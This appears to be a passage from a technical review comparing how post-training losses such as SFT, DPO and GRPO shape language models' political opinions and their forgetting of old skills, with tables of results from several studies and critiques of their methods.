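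Three base models of seven or eight billion parameters went through five training sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in either order. The earlier stages used balanced data, so only the last stage could favour one group. Every sequence began with SFT because the base models could not answer in the required format and picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. The design therefore includes no model trained with DPO or GRPO alone.

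The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, excluding answers that match neither group. If 70% of the training examples favour the first group and the model scores 90%, training has amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points.

All five training sequences amplified the imbalance on rewordings of the training questions, and the two that ended with GRPO amplified it least. On questions outside the training data, opinions moved in the same direction but not as far, and they changed little once the first group's share went below 30% or above 70%. The training sequence affected amplification more than the base model or the choice of groups did.

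Amplification under SFT is surprising, because the exact minimum of cross-entropy reproduces the proportions in the data. The scoring method explains only part of it. The most probable option was taken as the model's answer, so a model that matches the data by giving one option a probability of 70% can score 100%. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored the full probabilities. When the models reasoned in writing before they answered, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the data.

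Amplification also depended on the order of the later stages. It was weakest when GRPO came after DPO, but strong when DPO came after GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all the same. This leaves little for GRPO to learn from, because it relies on differences in reward among those samples. If this is right, amplification was low partly because GRPO barely changed a model that earlier stages had trained on balanced data.

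### Reversing an opinion the model already holds

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues also varied the model's starting opinion. They trained 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, which gave the copies Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy further on the five sequences, using all 11 mixtures for the final stage. The SFT-only sequence therefore had two rounds of SFT.

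A second round of SFT could make any copy neutral, and the final mixture that did so was always between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on a balanced mixture left each copy close to its earlier opinion, and neutralising a strongly partisan copy took a clear majority of answers from the other side. With GRPO, some copies did not become neutral under any mixture.

The difference between SFT and DPO follows from their formulas. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the Republican one 99% of the time. Balanced SFT data have their minimum at 50%, wherever the model starts. Balanced DPO data contain as many pairs in favour of one answer as of the other, and at the start these push with equal strength in opposite directions, so the model stays at 99%. For DPO's exact solution to be neutral, the share q of pairs that favour the Democratic answer must satisfy:

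$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta} = \frac{0.99}{0.01}$$

With β at 0.1, q is 61%. A model that starts at 80% needs a q of only 53%. Training that stops before the minimum would need a larger majority.

GRPO has a different problem because a group of identical answers produces no training signal. If a model gives one answer 99% of the time, all eight samples in a group will agree about 92% of the time. The stronger the model's opinion, the less often a group includes an alternative that GRPO could reward.

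The loss, the data and the model's history interact. The same balanced data remove a bias under SFT but preserve it under DPO, so a developer who knows only that the data are balanced can't predict whether the bias will remain.

A model's training history can also matter when the agreement score no longer reflects it. Liu and colleagues tried to change the finished models' opinions in several ways, including telling them to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer, and shrinking the weight changes from the last stage of training. The table shows how many answers switched sides in models with two training stages.

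| Opinion after the first stage, then after the last | Switched after the instruction | Switched after shrinking the weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, then neutral | 58% | 7% |
| Neutral, then Democratic | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic, then Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican, then Democratic | 2% | 59% |
| Republican, then Republican | 2% | 0% |
| Democratic, then Republican | 6% | 48% |

Models that had learned a clear opinion in the first stage mostly did not follow the instruction, even if later training had reversed that opinion. But a reversed opinion was easy to undo by changing the weights. The later-stage losses explained little of the variation. Two models with the same final opinions may therefore differ because of their first-stage data, and testing only their opinions would not reveal this difference.

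Models can also pick up opinions from another model's answers to unrelated questions. Liu and colleagues had opinionated models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, including the mathematics set GSM8K, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination the researchers tested, the smaller models acquired their teachers' leanings. An experiment that changes which model writes the training answers may therefore also change the trained model's values, even if the questions are about arithmetic.

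### Do preference losses leave values alone?

With ordinary training data, which are not built around opinions, the SFT stage seems to matter most. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions about 11 contested topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The researchers repeated the test throughout training to see when the answers changed.

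They first trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with SFT on either WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers by 38 points, while Alpaca raised it by one point and raised the supportive share by 15. The loss was the same in both cases, and the shifts match the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Most of the change from WildChat came in the first tenth of training, whereas persona drift appeared only in long runs.

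The researchers then continued training with PPO, DPO or SimPO on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They concluded that this changed the models' stances very little and suspected that the datasets were the reason. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took similar stances and differed mainly in style or length.

To test this, they had a language model write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They labeled the supportive answer as chosen in one version of the data and the opposed answer as chosen in the other. The table shows changes in percentage points. The synthetic-pair figures are for Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat, and the UltraFeedback figures appear to be for the same model.

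| Topic and loss | UltraFeedback: change in support | Supportive answer chosen: change in support | Opposed answer chosen: change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, PPO | +5 | −1 | +1 |
| Abortion, DPO | +7 | +84 | +90 |
| Abortion, SimPO | +11 | +43 | 0 |
| Immigration, PPO | +11 | 0 | +8 |
| Immigration, DPO | +2 | +53 | +46 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +18 | +15 | +2 |
| Climate action, PPO | +20 | +5 | +4 |
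| Climate action, DPO | +1 | +44 | +57 |
| Climate action, SimPO | +27 | +24 | +2 |

The explanation based on the datasets fits the DPO results well. With the same loss and settings, training on UltraFeedback hardly changed support, but training on pairs whose responses took different positions on the topic changed stances by 44 to 90 points. On questions of value, UltraFeedback resembles the balanced mixtures of Liu and colleagues, which also left DPO models near their starting opinions.

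The explanation fits PPO and SimPO less well. On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points and PPO raised it by 20. These shifts are hard to call minimal, given that SFT on Alpaca shifted support for immigration by 15. Both losses also raised support for climate action at least as much on UltraFeedback as on the pairs designed to raise it. Something other than the contrast in stance must have caused the shifts on UltraFeedback.

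Bhatia and colleagues attribute the different results to the loss formulas. They argue that SimPO stops pushing the two responses in a pair apart once they reach the target margin, and that the KL penalty holds PPO near the SFT model. They did find that PPO's stances moved further with a weaker penalty. However, DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of SimPO and PPO (10⁻⁵ versus 5 × 10⁻⁷), which alone could explain much of its lead. They varied SimPO's target margin, with little effect, but a fair comparison would also vary the learning rate.

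PPO's stability may also depend on the starting model. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO on pairs that favoured opposition raised opposition to immigration by 37 points, compared with 26 for DPO. But the paper reports identical changes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B on every topic, so at least one of the two sets must be wrong.

Bhatia and colleagues also say that DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already leans towards and only partly shifts it towards others. The immigration results fit this claim, but on abortion and climate action DPO moved the model further towards opposition than towards support. The results support a narrower conclusion, that DPO can change values a great deal when the two responses in a preference pair express different values, and that common preference datasets rarely contain such pairs.

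### Four combinations of loss and data source

The comparison of data sources in *RL's Razor* used Qwen 2.5 3B, which the researchers trained on chemistry questions in four ways:

| Source of the answers | Wrong answers lose probability | Only correct answers count |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, throughout training | GRPO | REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 |
| Other models, before training | SimPO | SFT |

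The researchers trained models with each method, using many combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings. They then compared how well models with the same chemistry accuracy had kept six older abilities, including general knowledge and programming. The two on-policy methods caused less forgetting than the two that used fixed answers, and the methods within each pair gave similar results. REINFORCE, one of the on-policy methods, amounts to SFT on the model's latest correct answers, so a likelihood objective preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, the other on-policy method.

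The experiment used SimPO in this cell because a simpler loss, which raised the probability of correct answers and lowered that of wrong ones, was unstable. Its version of SimPO compares total log-probabilities instead of the usual per-token averages, with β and the target margin both set to 1. The totals of two long answers can easily differ by 20. The loss has almost no effect on a pair if the correct answer leads by that much, and its full effect if the wrong answer does. A result from one unusual preference loss on one task is weak evidence about preference losses in general. Using wrong answers can also affect outcomes that the grid did not measure, such as pass@k.

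### The KL law and the best possible labels

*RL's Razor* proposes that the data source matters because forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence. The researchers found this using a small image task, where they could train hundreds of networks to completion. A network first learned to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct label, so there were many correct solutions. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

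A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted the results of both SFT and reinforcement learning, with an R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) of 0.96. In the language models, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well in the image task, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. KL divergence in the opposite direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, so the experiment provides little evidence about which direction matters.

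Suppose that, for a picture of an even digit, the starting network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. A new network that gives every even label a probability of 0.2 would be perfectly accurate, and so would one that always answers "0". With the new network as P and the starting one as Q, the KL divergence is about 0.11 for the first and 1.71 for the second. SFT towards the second network requires a much larger change for no gain in accuracy.

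Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions close to the original model. If a model samples its own answers and keeps only the correct ones, the kept answers follow the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the model. *RL's Razor* proves that repeated updates of this kind lead to the closest perfect solution, under conditions that neural networks do not fully meet.

The researchers tested the explanation by calculating the closest accurate labels for each picture and training networks on them with SFT. The resulting networks forgot less than those trained with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the curve, because the researchers deliberately changed the labels while keeping the likelihood loss. There are no such perfect labels for language models. But when the researchers used SFT to train a model on answers from another model that had finished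 reinforcement learning, the new model learned and forgot roughly as much as the one that produced the answers.

### SFT on fresh answers

*Retaining by Doing* reaches a similar conclusion by removing parts of GRPO one at a time. Removing the KL penalty that reinforcement learning usually includes barely changed learning or forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

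They next replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, which does not compare each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, so under REINFORCE wrong answers have no influence on training. The table shows the gain on the new task, followed by the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement. In Countdown, the model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target.

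| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
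| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

REINFORCE often learned less than SFT, and a model that learns little is likely to forget less. Qwen on Countdown is the cleanest comparison, because REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT there and caused no forgetting. Comparing rewards within a group seems to help the model learn the new task, but it isn't necessary for keeping old skills.

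The most direct test of the loss kept SFT but had the model write new answers at the start of each pass and train on the correct ones. On instruction following and general knowledge, two Qwen models were about as accurate as with SFT on another model's answers, or more accurate, with little or no forgetting. In these experiments, a likelihood loss was enough to learn the tasks without much forgetting, provided that the answers were regenerated as the model changed.

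This seems to conflict with SFT's use of forward KL, which penalises a model more for dropping answers than reinforcement learning's reverse KL does. The researchers simulated both methods with bell curves, using one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model had a single peak, SFT forgot less, losing 0.64 of the overlap with old knowledge against 0.70 for reinforcement learning. When the model started with two peaks, reinforcement learning could move one and leave the other almost unchanged, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. Reinforcement learning also forgot when the new task was very far from both peaks.

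The same researchers found weaker support for the KL law. Across their two smallest models, three tasks and three methods, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned general knowledge, SFT on another model's answers produced three times as much KL divergence as SFT on its own initial answers, but a smaller drop on other tasks (11.9 points compared with 14.0). KL divergence helps predict how much a model forgets but doesn't determine it.

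### The account of Lai and colleagues

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, explain the advantage of reinforcement learning differently. They trained a Qwen vision-language model on seven tasks in sequence. With SFT, accuracy on the first task, a set of science questions, had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence. On MMMU, a general test with images, the model scored 52.1% before this training, 40.1% after SFT and 54.2% after reinforcement learning.

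*RL's Razor* says that Lai and colleagues' explanation is negative examples, while *Retaining by Doing* says it is the way GRPO compares rewards. Lai and colleagues themselves emphasise selection in a June 2026 revision. GRPO takes a group of attempts at a question and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, so if every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the question has no effect on the model. SFT trains on that question anyway and forces the model towards an answer it could not have produced.

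The four-way experiment is evidence against negative examples being the main cause of low forgetting, because training with REINFORCE caused little forgetting without them. It does not rule out selection as the cause, because REINFORCE also ignores questions that the model never answers correctly.

SFT on a model's own initial answers is a better test of selection. *Retaining by Doing* kept only the correct answers, which removed any question the model always failed. After training this way on general knowledge, Llama 3.2 1B still lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Selection may help, but it did not prevent forgetting when the answers came from the model as it was before training.

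Lai and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for reinforcement learning (10⁻⁵ versus 10⁻⁶), and much smaller batches for SFT. Some of the difference they set out to explain may therefore come from the size of the updates.

### Is SFT's forgetting a matter of tuning?

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach challenged the view that on-policy data are what prevents forgetting. They argued that researchers usually choose SFT settings for performance on the new task, and that those settings can weaken old skills for a tiny gain. When Qwen 2.5 7B learned to use software tools, a lower learning rate and a smaller batch reduced its score on the new task by 1.03 points, about one of the 97 test questions, but preserved 9.27 points more of its older abilities.

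They also reran the case in *Retaining by Doing* where Llama 3.1 8B learned general knowledge and SFT caused the worst forgetting. With different settings, SFT on data that came entirely from another model matched GRPO's gain on the new task and lost essentially none of the older abilities.

*Retaining by Doing* had also tried a lower learning rate, but found that SFT then did not reach the same accuracy, even after more training. Batch size may explain the difference. With the number of passes fixed, smaller batches give the model more updates, so its weights can change as much overall in smaller steps.

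Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method with no rejected answers. The model writes an answer, and a copy of the model that can also see a correct example supplies the target probabilities for each token. Self-distillation preserved old skills over a wider range of settings than SFT, but it also caused a lot of forgetting under the most aggressive ones. On-policy data may therefore make training safer without being essential, and how much they help depends on the learning rate.

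*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT data contain many tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions, while the model's own answers contain few. Leaving those tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting. The researchers attribute the forgetting to the conflicting data rather than to SFT itself, but a different loss could have the same effect as leaving the tokens out, since cross-entropy produces its largest gradients on them.

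Correct data can also cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classifier that training on correct examples can disrupt earlier knowledge if the model also learns an arbitrary style from them. The image task in *RL's Razor* also combines correct examples with an arbitrary style when every even digit is labeled "0". In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, which already wrote more like its teacher. The same answers under the same loss can thus be close to on-policy for one model and far off-policy for another. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) applies this by keeping the SFT loss and using sampling to bring the training answers closer to the model's own.

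### Filling the grid at intermediate weights

None of these experiments varied the mixing weight ω. *RL's Razor* compared pure SFT with a pure preference loss on fixed data, so a model trained on a mixture of the two could forget less than under either loss alone, or more than under either. A fuller experiment would train at several values of ω on answers from another model, on answers the model itself wrote before training, and on new answers it writes after each pass. It would repeat every combination at several learning rates, since Joshi and colleagues showed how much the comparison can depend on the learning rate.

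With refreshed data, models trained with different values of ω would also train on different answers. One way to avoid this is to save the correct and incorrect answers from a single run and train the other models on them in the same order. If forgetting still changes with ω, the loss affects it directly. If forgetting changes only when each model generates its own answers, the loss affects it through those answers.

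Forgetting might stay level across ω but differ between data sources, as the four existing cells suggest. It might instead increase with ω on another model's answers but stay level on fresh ones, which would be an interaction between loss and data. Researchers should compare the models at equal accuracy on the new task as well as after equal numbers of training steps.

For values, the missing cells are easier to fill. Researchers could start from chat models that already answer in the right format, give them opposite opinions, and train them on balanced pairs at different values of ω. The formulas make a precise prediction for a question with two one-token answers, if the model begins by giving one of them 99% of the time. With DPO as the preference loss and β at 0.1, the exact minimum is:

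| ω | Probability of the answer the model started with |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 1 | 50% |

Nearly all of the change comes before ω reaches 0.1, so most of the sweep's settings would need to be below that value. A real model may not reach these minima. Checkpoints saved during training would show how much of the old opinion remains only because training stopped early.
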